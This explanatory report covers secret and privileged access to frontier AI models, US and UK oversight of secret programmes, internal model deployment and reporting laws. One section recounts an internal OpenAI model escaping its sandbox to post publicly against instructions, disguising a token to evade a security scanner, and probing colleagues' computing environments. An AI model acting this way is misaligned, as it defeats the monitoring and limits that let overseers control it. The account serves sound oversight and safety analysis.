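# Secret and unpublicised privileged access to frontier AI models, and its oversight

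## What privileged access is, and how secret programmes are normally overseen

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models, and most people use them through a chat service or a paid interface for programmers. Privileged access is use of a model on better terms than the public gets. A privileged user may get a model earlier, get a stronger model, have fewer safeguards or more computing power, or control the model itself.

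Privileged access goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in steps and shared it with selected partners. Louise Marie Hurel recounts this in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. She distinguishes the groups that now get access on special terms: governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and cyber defenders who use it to find holes in their own systems. A developer's own staff also have privileged access, since they can use a model before anyone else.

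Privileged access is often unpublicised, meaning that no one announces it, whether or not the law makes it secret. This does not prove wrongdoing, and much of the access is routine. But newspapers, courts and voters cannot examine access they have never heard of, so oversight falls to whatever special arrangements a country has for secret programmes. Legislatures designed those arrangements for spies, weapons and foreign operations, and they fit AI models poorly.

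### Six separate advantages

The simplest form of privileged access is earlier use. Under an executive order of June 2026, the United States government can preview certain new models before the developer's other "trusted partners" and the public. Another form is access to a stronger model than others can use, an advantage that can last well beyond a launch date. Anthropic first gave a limited group access to its Mythos model, including cyber defenders in a scheme called Project Glasswing, while everyone else could use only the company's other models.

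Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block certain uses. A vetted security tester might receive a version that will write a working attack on a piece of software, which the public version would refuse to do. Computing power matters because a model can do more work when it runs for longer or in many copies at once. An agency running ten thousand copies could search much more of a country's software for flaws than a subscriber who has the same model with a monthly usage cap.

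Another advantage is holding the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A defence ministry with the weights on its own servers can run the model without the developer, which cannot block its queries or switch the model off. Holding the weights is no privilege with open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, because anybody can download them. The last advantage is freedom from logging. If a developer keeps records of what customers ask and what the model answers, its staff can check them for misuse. If a customer's contract turns logging off, the company has no such records to check.

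Early use, a stronger model, weaker safeguards and extra computing power change what a user can do. Holding the model's weights or being exempt from logging also changes who can later find out what the user did, so these two forms of access are a more serious concern for oversight, even when the model is ordinary.

Privileged access does not necessarily give a decisive edge. In a RUSI commentary, Hurel warns against treating pre-release access as inherently better, since tests before release are a poor guide to what a model adds in a real operation. Operator skill and the software around the model also matter a great deal. She gives the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's own account, used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

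### Degrees of secrecy

Secrecy also comes in degrees, and people who write about "secret" AI access often run them together. From the loosest to the tightest:

1. Unannounced. The developer or the user has simply published nothing. No contract or law forbids anyone to mention the arrangement.
2. Confidential by contract. The parties have promised silence. Someone who breaks the promise risks a lawsuit or a job, but not usually prison.
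3. Classified. A government has marked the information as secret, and disclosure can be a crime. Officials with the right clearance and a need to know may still see it.
4. Special access programme. The government adds limits on top of ordinary classification, so that a high clearance alone does not open the door.
5. Unacknowledged programme. The existence of the special access programme is itself secret, though members of the relevant committees of Congress may know of it.
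6. "Waived" programme. The Secretary of Defense withholds details even from most members of those committees and gives them only to a few senior legislators.

The duty to inform a legislature does not increase steadily along this scale. In the United States, it depends on the kind of programme or activity. Special access programmes, at the secret end, have detailed reporting rules, but none of these apply when a company gives a civilian agency access to a model under an ordinary confidentiality clause, without announcing it. Unclassified access can therefore escape congressional notice more easily than a programme whose name is secret.

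### What a legislature can do about a secret programme

A legislature has five main tools. It can refuse money or attach conditions to it. It can insist on prior notice, so that at least some members hear of a programme before it starts. It can demand records, which let it reconstruct a decision without relying on officials' memories. It can go further and have someone with a clearance visit the site, read the files and question the staff. In the United States, much of this inspection work falls to inspectors general, who are watchdogs inside the departments. Finally, it can impose sanctions, from a public hearing or a blocked appointment to a criminal referral.

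The tools depend on one another. A legislator who is notified of a programme but cannot see its records has only the official's account, and records that reveal misconduct do little if nobody can be sanctioned for it. With AI, the most useful record, the log of what a user asked the model to do, may be held by a private company or may not exist.

### Special access programmes

The main rule for the Pentagon is 10 U.S.C. 119, which covers congressional oversight of special access programmes. Its central requirement is that a programme "may not be initiated until" the Secretary of Defense has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed. Those committees are Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber, and the defence subcommittees of Appropriations.

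The section also requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year. By 1 March the Secretary must briefly describe each programme and give its milestones, its actual cost in every past year and its estimated cost for future years. By 1 February the Secretary must justify each new programme and list any similar existing technology or programme. The Secretary must normally give 14 days' notice before declassifying anything about a programme.

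The Secretary may leave information out of the reports, case by case, on finding that including it "would adversely affect the national security". A programme treated this way is called "waived". The Secretary must then give the missing information, with reasons, to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defence committee. That is eight of the 535 members of Congress if only full committees are counted, and at most twelve if the two subcommittees are included. The waiver covers the contents of reports but not the 30-day rule, so as the law is written, even a waived programme needs notice to the committees before it begins.

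The other qualification is that the yearly reporting duty may no longer apply. According to an editorial note in the U.S. Code, it ended on 31 December 2021 under a 2016 law that cut back many reporting duties, but the code still prints both subsections in full. The note does not affect the rule requiring notice before a programme starts.

Other parts of the government have their own versions. Intelligence agencies run "controlled access programs", and the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* entitles the committees to a briefing on each one at least twice a year. The Code has a parallel rule for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile, and another section for special access programmes in the remaining departments. In 2022 Congress added *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other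 provisions of law*, which covers any similar sensitive programme in the federal government, including one that the President personally directs.

| Where the programme sits | Who hears before it starts | Waiting period | How far officials can narrow the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Defence committees | 30 days | Details of reports may go to chairmen and senior minority members only |
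| Nuclear weapons agency | Defence committees | 30 days | The agency's head may waive the notice and the wait, and must then inform chairmen and senior minority members |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and four party leaders | None fixed, but no spending before notice | No general waiver; some urgent transfers between programmes may skip notice |
| Other departments | Party leaders and the committees responsible for the department, its budget and government oversight | 30 days | Details may leave the report, but the same committees still receive them |
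| Anything else | Four party leaders | 30 days, and no spending before a briefing | The circle is already four people |

The row for other departments could matter for AI because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department. If Commerce ran its early access to models as a special access programme, a fairly wide set of committees would have to be told. This rule would not apply if Commerce used ordinary classification instead.

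According to the legal reference site PolicyRisk, the law also bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defence committees' access to classified programmes that the committees could already see when the defence act for 2022 became law.

### Intelligence, covert action and the Gang of Eight

A different set of rules applies to intelligence activities, whatever the programme is labelled. Under 50 U.S.C. 3091, the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the President must keep the intelligence committees of both chambers "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The President must also promptly report any illegal activity and any corrective action. Notice gives the committees a chance to object, but the section does not require their approval before an activity begins.

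50 U.S.C. 3092, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires agency heads to report significant planned activities and significant failures to the congressional intelligence committees in writing, with the facts and an explanation of why they matter. On request, they must also hand over records, including the legal basis for what they did. These duties apply only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. However, under section 3091, officials may not read the chapter as authority to withhold information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure.

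None of these sections mentions AI, and whether an agency's purchase of a frontier model counts as a significant planned activity probably depends on what the agency means to do with it. Under a nearby section, 50 U.S.C. 3095, when an intelligence agency transfers defence equipment or services worth more than $1 million to an outside recipient, the transfer automatically counts as significant, with some exceptions. There is no equivalent rule for powerful new tools that an agency acquires.

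Covert action has the strictest rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, 50 U.S.C. 3093, defines it as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Before any agency acts, the President must determine in a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the President may decide before the finding is written, but the decision must be recorded at the time and turned into a written finding within 48 hours. Except in such an emergency, a finding cannot authorise action already taken.

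Each finding must list every agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether the President expects any person or organisation outside the government and its contractors to do so. A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute, and no covert action may aim to influence politics, public opinion, policies or media inside the United States.

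Congress wrote most of these rules in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials had funded a secret policy with money from outside the budget. Until then, the Senate's intelligence committee had relied partly on an informal agreement with the head of the CIA (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

The President normally reports a finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" he may report it instead to the Gang of Eight: the chairmen and senior minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. He may also include other congressional leaders. He must give written reasons for the restriction, and within 180 days he must either open the finding to the full committees or explain in writing why he will not.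 While access is restricted, the other committee members are entitled to know that the finding exists and to receive a general description of it. Congress added the 180-day review and the general description only in 2010.

A looser rule applies if the President gives nobody prior notice. He must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the U.S. Code doesn't set a number of days.

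The eight legislators who receive this information are limited in what they can do with it, because they cannot raise it on the floor of the House or take it to the press. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) says that some notifications are briefings at which nobody takes notes or keeps a written record. After such a briefing, a legislator who wanted to show that an official had misled her would have only her memory as evidence.

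### The money rules, and the military exception

Congress has more control through funding than through notification. Under 50 U.S.C. 3094, an intelligence agency may spend appropriated money on an activity only if Congress specifically authorised the money for it, or if one of a few exceptions applies. The main exception is reprogramming, which means moving money already granted by Congress from one purpose to another. The new activity must be a higher priority, and the move must meet an emergent need, improve effectiveness or increase efficiency. The intelligence and appropriations committees must also receive notice. Before 2010, agencies had to meet a narrower test of "unforeseen requirements", which are much harder to claim than efficiency.

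An agency may not spend money on anything for which Congress has denied funding, and nobody in government may spend money on a covert action before the President has issued a finding. According to a statement in the record of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993), "specifically authorized" means authorized by statute, so approval from the committees is not enough.

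An agency may use money from outside the budget only for activities that it reports to the committees under agreed procedures. All these clauses apply to funds, so if a company lends an agency a model for free, there may be no spending to authorise. If the model is used in a covert action, the finding might still have to disclose the company as an outside participant, but only if the company played a significant part and was not already a contractor.

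The widest gap is in the definition of covert action, which excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities or routine support to such activities", as well as activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. Intelligence gathering still falls under the general duty to inform the committees. The Congressional Research Service's companion paper on definitions explains that the armed forces can carry out operations that look much like covert action, but which the Pentagon classes as traditional military activities or as preparation of the environment for later operations. Congress oversees these differently, without a presidential finding. The Congressional Research Service's guide to notification rules treats military cyber operations outside covert action as another separate category. Two teams could therefore use the same model against the same foreign network and have different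 obligations to Congress, depending on whose authority they acted under.

Sections 3091 to 3094 and section 119 set no penalty for failing to notify Congress. Spending money that Congress never appropriated can break a separate law that does carry penalties. When the only breach is a failure to notify, any punishment depends on what Congress can do politically once it finds out.

### The British arrangement

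Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which operates under a 2013 act, examines the spending, administration and policy of the intelligence agencies. Parliament appoints its nine members from MPs and peers nominated by the Prime Minister. The committee can normally demand evidence on operational matters only if they are of significant national interest and no longer part of a continuing operation. The Prime Minister can keep sensitive passages out of its published reports.

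Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, leads a group of judicial commissioners. Except in urgent cases, they must approve a minister's warrant for interception, hacking or bulk data collection before it takes effect. The Commissioner's inspectors then visit the agencies and check their records. This system provides stronger inspection than the American notice rules but gives elected politicians less early warning. A warrant covers the intrusion rather than the tool, so an agency might not need fresh approval to use a new model to sift data it lawfully holds.

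### Good reasons for secrecy, and who gets to decide

Secrecy has legitimate uses. When a model finds flaws in widely used software, defenders need time to repair them before attackers learn where to look. Test methods also need protection, because examiners learn little from a dangerous-capability test if the developer can train the model on its questions. A military or intelligence operation can fail, or people can die, if its target learns which tools the other side has.

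Most of these reasons for secrecy weaken with time, as owners repair the flaws and operations end. The reasons also justify hiding specific details more than hiding how access is arranged. One can keep the list of software flaws secret while publishing who may apply for access, who approves applications and how long access lasts.

Hurel makes a similar complaint. She borrows the term "securitisation" from security studies to describe how people recast an issue as an existential threat, which then justifies exceptional measures and "a narrower circle of decision-making" outside ordinary politics. In the RUSI commentary she accepts that government access to models is not new and can be legitimate, and that tiered access can be sensible. She objects to the American order of June 2026 because the threshold for which models the government previews is classified, so outsiders cannot check the criteria.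 She contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, under which the AI Office can also demand access to models, but on a published legal basis.

Events that month gave her an example. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to two models by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company ended up suspending access for all its customers, so a single letter determined who could use the models worldwide.

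Hurel's commentary argues a position and gives her own views, not her institute's. She does not show that the narrow circle chose worse than a wider one would have, and some of the harms she expects, such as developing countries turning to Chinese open models, are forecasts. Her point about the circle itself is harder to dismiss, because when officials treat access as a security question, the people who can contest the decision are mostly those the officials choose to tell, plus the few legislators they must tell by statute.

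### Five questions

We can compare cases as different as a chatbot on a military network and a secret sale of missiles by asking the same questions about each.

1. Who granted the access? It may have been a company executive, a minister or a president. Whoever it was can usually also withdraw it, unless the user already holds the weights.
2. Who paid? An ordinary appropriation leaves a trail through several committees. Reprogrammed money leaves a thinner one, and a gift may leave none.
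3. Who could see the use? This turns on logs: whether they exist, who holds them, and whether anyone independent of the user may read them.
4. Which outside body learned of it, and when? Eight legislators at a briefing without notes are not the same as a full committee with documents, and notice afterwards is not the same as notice before.
5. How did it come to light? A published report suggests that the official channels worked. A leak may mean that they failed, or that no rule covered the case to begin with. An account from unnamed officials also deserves less weight than a contract or a court filing. And since cases that stayed secret are missing from any list, the known ones cannot show how common such access is.

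## Models that AI companies use before anyone outside knows of them

A developer's staff often have access to a new frontier model for weeks or months before its release, and for part of that time nobody outside the company may know it exists. Policy writers call a model that outsiders don't know about an "undisclosed model", and use "internal deployment" to mean a developer's use of its own models for its own work.

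The company grants itself this access and pays for it, so Congress cannot stop it by refusing funds. The company keeps whatever logs exist, and outsiders depend on what the company must report by law or chooses to announce.

### Why companies hold models back

Much of the delay is ordinary preparation. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute (a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration), describes several weeks of work between training and release. Engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests, build systems that make it cheap enough to serve to many users, and improve its performance on important tasks. OpenAI, for example, announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

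A company also has a commercial reason to delay releasing a model that speeds up AI research, because rivals could use it too. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, gives the example of a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. The America First Policy Institute cites a report by Anthropic that its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80% of it. Lines of code are a crude measure of research progress, but a company that believes such figures has good reason to start using its best model immediately.

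*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes this reasoning further and concludes that companies may cut back on releases and could use some models only internally. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive workers. If a model could do their job, a company with a few hundred researchers might gain the equivalent of millions, build a better model sooner, and use that one to build the next. Income from selling access could look small by comparison, and every sale would give competitors the same tool.

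Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also co-founded, already fits this forecast, since it has never released a model. The largest developers still sell most of what they build, and in October 2026 OpenAI said it was working to release even the internal model behind its latest mathematics results.

### What staff can do that customers cannot

Customers reach a model through a fixed interface with limited permissions, and the developer usually logs the traffic. Employees can have much looser access, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). They may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each request), change the model's behavioural rules, or connect it to other tools and models. The model itself can get permission to read the company's private code, write experimental code and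 launch training runs.

Researchers also use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. These are useful for experiments that refusals would disrupt. An attacker who obtained one would have a stronger tool than any model on sale.

Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who controls a model's system prompt could instruct the model to act in the employee's own interest. They cite reports from early 2025 that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok 3 included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed. Grok 3 was public, so many outsiders were examining its answers. Far fewer people would see a similar instruction in an internal model.

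The number of people with access also matters. A company may open an internal model to all staff and contractors, or only to chosen teams or a few leaders. A smaller group makes leaks and casual misuse less likely, but leaves fewer people who could notice a problem and object. At the extreme, only the chief executive might have access. A later section examines the arguments about seizures of power that start from this case.

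Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculative, because in April 2025 they found no public evidence of the permissions that companies gave their internal models. OpenAI has since provided some evidence of this kind.

### A pause that the public learned of afterwards

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The model could work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff was using it under monitoring. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that the company had paused that use because of the model's behaviour.

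In one case, staff gave the model a public benchmark that rewards faster training of a small language model, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted the work on GitHub. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method, including Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the benchmark.

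In another case the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from the server that ran its evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt after it detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote in its comments that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

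OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it, since each step may look harmless on its own. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments.

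OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account. The episode is good evidence for starting with a small, monitored group, because OpenAI found the problems and stopped. But the company alone decided how serious the failures were and when to resume. Its account mentions no outside body and gives no date for the pause. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

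### How far ahead the internal models are

The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It gives no calculation, and individual cases vary a good deal. According to Stix and colleagues, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched half a year later.

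In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to the company's account, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, the model solved five of six problems for 35 of 42 points, without internet access or software tools, and three former medallists marked its proofs. At the end of August, after the launch of GPT-5, AI Frontiers still expected the olympiad model to stay unreleased for months. By February 2026, OpenAI had described in *Our First Proof submissions* how it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems.

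The most detailed case is from that autumn. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its flagship. OpenAI had been training the internal model since 28 August. Staff set the model to work on the problem on 1 September, and by 5 September about 10,000 copies running at once had found the proof.

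An undisclosed model may still be in training when a company starts using it. OpenAI's staff started using this one four days into the training period and switched to a further-trained version before the project ended. The model's advantage over public models came partly from computing power.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from the same model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the set contained 722 manuscripts from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. On 29 November, nearly three months after staff first used the model, Infobae's *OpenAI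 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described it as not public.

A company that has exclusive use of a model for three months may have a lead of less than three months, because rivals may have released something comparable in the meantime. These cases also come from the companies' own announcements, which favour successes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

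OpenAI did submit one later result to outside judges. On 26 October it announced that an unreleased model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It held back the 1,147-page proof while five physicists assessed it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, mainly after checking a version of the proof in computer code. Their assessment covered only the proof, so it doesn't indicate what the model could do to a computer network.

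A dispute over the Navier–Stokes result shows how little outsiders can check, because OpenAI holds the records that might settle it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on a closely related problem. According to Infobae, they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

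### What regulators can see

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read broadly enough to include internal use. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at the main American and European frameworks of 2025 and were less optimistic, because obligations often start when a model reaches outside users, which may never happen. Regulators also tend to assess a model at fixed points, while an internal model can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, retrain it and add tools throughout February, and report nothing because it considered each change too small to matter.

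The remaining problem is that a regulator can demand records only if it knows a company has a model worth asking about, and when the model is internal, it often needs the records to find that out. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty under the bill to take part in evaluations, and the department might never learn of it.

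Three frameworks address internal use more directly. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's reading of the clauses and on *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

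| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess internal use | Large developers must review risks before they release a model or "use it extensively internally" (section 22757.12(a)) | Nearly identical wording (section 1421), for models with some presence in New York | Signatories assess risks along the "entire model lifecycle" (Measure 1.2), if the AI Act covers the model |
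| Regular report | Summary of the risk assessments for internal use, every quarter (section 22757.12(d)) | The same, every quarter (section 1422) | No fixed interval; a detailed model report when the model goes on the market (Measure 7.1), with updates after material changes (Measure 7.6) |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
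| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Measure 9.3) |
| What the public sees | The developer's general safety framework, on its website, but not the quarterly summaries | The same | The Code does not specify what to publish about internal use |
| Further help for regulators | Protection and an anonymous channel for staff who handle the gravest risks | Developers must register, and renew every two years | The AI Office can request further documents |

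Neither American law defines "extensively". If a few dozen researchers use a model for experiments, a company could argue that it is still under development, even if their work shapes the company's next product. The quarterly reports are summaries that omit the underlying test data, and neither law gives the state an independent way to check them. OpenAI's summaries for 2026 may well mention the pause described above, but the public cannot find out whether they do.

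California's officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, but do not have to. This is much weaker than the advance notice Congress gets of a Pentagon special access programme.

In Europe, the AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, so it is unclear whether it covers purely internal ones. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal models qualify, because one of the Act's recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a working system, and the Act counts a system that a company puts into service for its "own use". They do not think the exemption for scientific research extends to commercial model development. Nobody has tested this reading. It is also hard to reconcile with their other finding, that for internal-only models the regulator mainly receives a "high-level description"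 of the company's safety process. If internal use places a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

### What a useful report would contain

Because the laws specify little about what a report on internal models should contain, Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four categories.

- **Capabilities.** How do the internal models relate to the public ones, and where are they stronger? How do they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing do they use?
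- **Usage.** What tasks do they perform, and for how long do they work without a human steering them? What proportion of changes to the training of frontier models does a human expert review?
- **Safety mitigations.** What monitoring and controls are in place, and has anyone tried to defeat them? How do the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour?
- **Governance.** Who has access, which uses does the company prohibit, and what will it do if a model behaves worryingly?

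These questions would also cover a model that customers can already buy, if the company uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, safety tests or generating training data. If they covered only unreleased models, a company could stop reporting on what its own staff do with a model once it released that model.

If companies find the full list too much, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise the questions about capability differences, safety mitigations, human review of training changes, and the response to worrying behaviour. They recommend a new report after every significant change, and at least every 90 days. The public would receive a summary, and regulators or trusted outside evaluators the sensitive details.

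Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure carries risks. A description of a monitor may help someone evade it, and news that a company has moved much of its computing to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Confidential reporting reduces both risks, but it does not show whether a report is true, which they treat as a limitation of their scheme. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later, but this depends on someone obtaining independent evidence. One way to get such evidence is to give an outside organisation access to the models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, which tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026.

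### The gap in Executive Order 14409

The federal early-access scheme of June 2026, set out in Executive Order 14409, has a similar weakness. The government's preview is voluntary and lasts for up to 30 days before the planned release to other partners. If the company plans no such release, the preview period has no start date. The America First Policy Institute calls this the undisclosed-models loophole.

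The order's text is less clear-cut than that name suggests. It also provides for developers and the government to decide together whether "model(s) under development" are powerful enough to qualify. The Institute concedes that this might include testing before any release is planned, though the order does not make clear at what stage. The June export controls on two Anthropic models left a clearer gap, because the letter imposing them named only those models, according to a reportedly leaked version. Some reports suggest that a successor finished training later that month and faced no controls.

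The Institute fears that a foreign state could steal an undisclosed model and so acquire better hacking tools than American defenders have. It also worries that employees, especially foreign nationals, could misuse one, but gives no example of this happening. Its claim that such models are "entirely unknown" to the government is overstated. California can forward its quarterly reports to Washington, and OpenAI publicly announced its strongest model within two weeks of starting to train it, although both kinds of disclosure are discretionary.

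The Institute proposes three remedies. The mildest is to read the order's phrase about models under development as including undisclosed ones, which would keep the scheme voluntary. A stronger option is for the President to require top companies to submit such models to agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury. The third is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, covering test scores, the computing power behind the models and any security weaknesses. This reporting could be compulsory or voluntary, and companies would not have to hand over the models.

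In each case the duty would begin as soon as a model matched or beat the company's best existing model on the government's classified cyber test. This would stop a company from avoiding scrutiny by never setting a release date. The rule could be hard to apply to a model that improves throughout training, because every better version would set a new best. A test of hacking skill might also miss a model with unusual abilities in biology, so the Institute wants similar tests for other dangers once those dangers become serious enough.

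### Who gains if the state has access

Closing the gap could create a different kind of privileged access. If a company must give the NSA a model that nobody else outside the company has, the agency gains a tool stronger than anything available to the public, other governments or most of Congress. The Institute regards this as a benefit because it wants agencies to have the best cyber capabilities "before they proliferate elsewhere", so that they can repair weak systems first. But the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government networks, and it could use the same model to find flaws to exploit.

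Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns about internal deployment would remain if companies merged with a government project or came under state control. The risk of theft might not fall either, because each additional holder of the models is another target. According to AI Frontiers, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting office, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

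The government should still know what companies have built, but these dangers are a reason to separate the power to test a model from the power to use it. AI Frontiers suggests extending the voluntary tests of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to earlier stages of development, which the centre could do without running intelligence operations. The Institute's reporting option would also inform officials about models without giving them a new one to use. As proposed, the reports would go only to executive agencies, and no existing rule clearly obliges those agencies to tell Congress. The President could keep Congress informed by sending the same monthly report to the intelligence committees.

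## The unpublished United States framework for early access to models

AI companies alone used to decide which outsiders could use a new model early. In the summer of 2026, the United States government began to share in that decision. President Trump published an outline of the scheme in an executive order in June. Officials then wrote a framework to carry it out, went through it with selected companies, and refused to release it to anyone else.

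### From company lists to government clearance

Anthropic gave cyber defenders early access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI kept its own partner list under its Daybreak programme. A company that runs such a list knows its customers and can cut off any that misuse the model. It also has commercial reasons to prefer some customers to others, and nobody outside the company has to approve its choices.

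The government at first acted as a tester. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation widened its testing agreements with developers. The center's staff could examine unreleased models with reduced safeguards, or none, to assess their abilities and national security risks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, muddles the order of events, so its account deserves caution. But the arrangement it describes makes sense, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if safeguards block it from hacking.

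Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, also gave officials a role in choosing users. Ten days later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sent Anthropic the order that led the company to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-partisan group suing for records of the scheme. The bureau had never used its export powers for a comparable purpose.

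When Mythos 5 became available again, only a limited set of "trusted partners" could use it at first. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), government agencies designated these partners and have not published their names or the criteria. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

OpenAI accepted similar limits without any public order. Protect Democracy cites a CNBC report of 26 June that the company was restricting new models to trusted partners at the government's request. Its complaint also alleges a private agreement, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims their client believes but cannot yet prove. Better evidence of the government's role emerged four months later in the lawsuit.

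### The order, step by step

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the order in full. Section 3, on early access, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret test and a voluntary framework.

The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) and the Department of Homeland Security design a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Department of War acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments must consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

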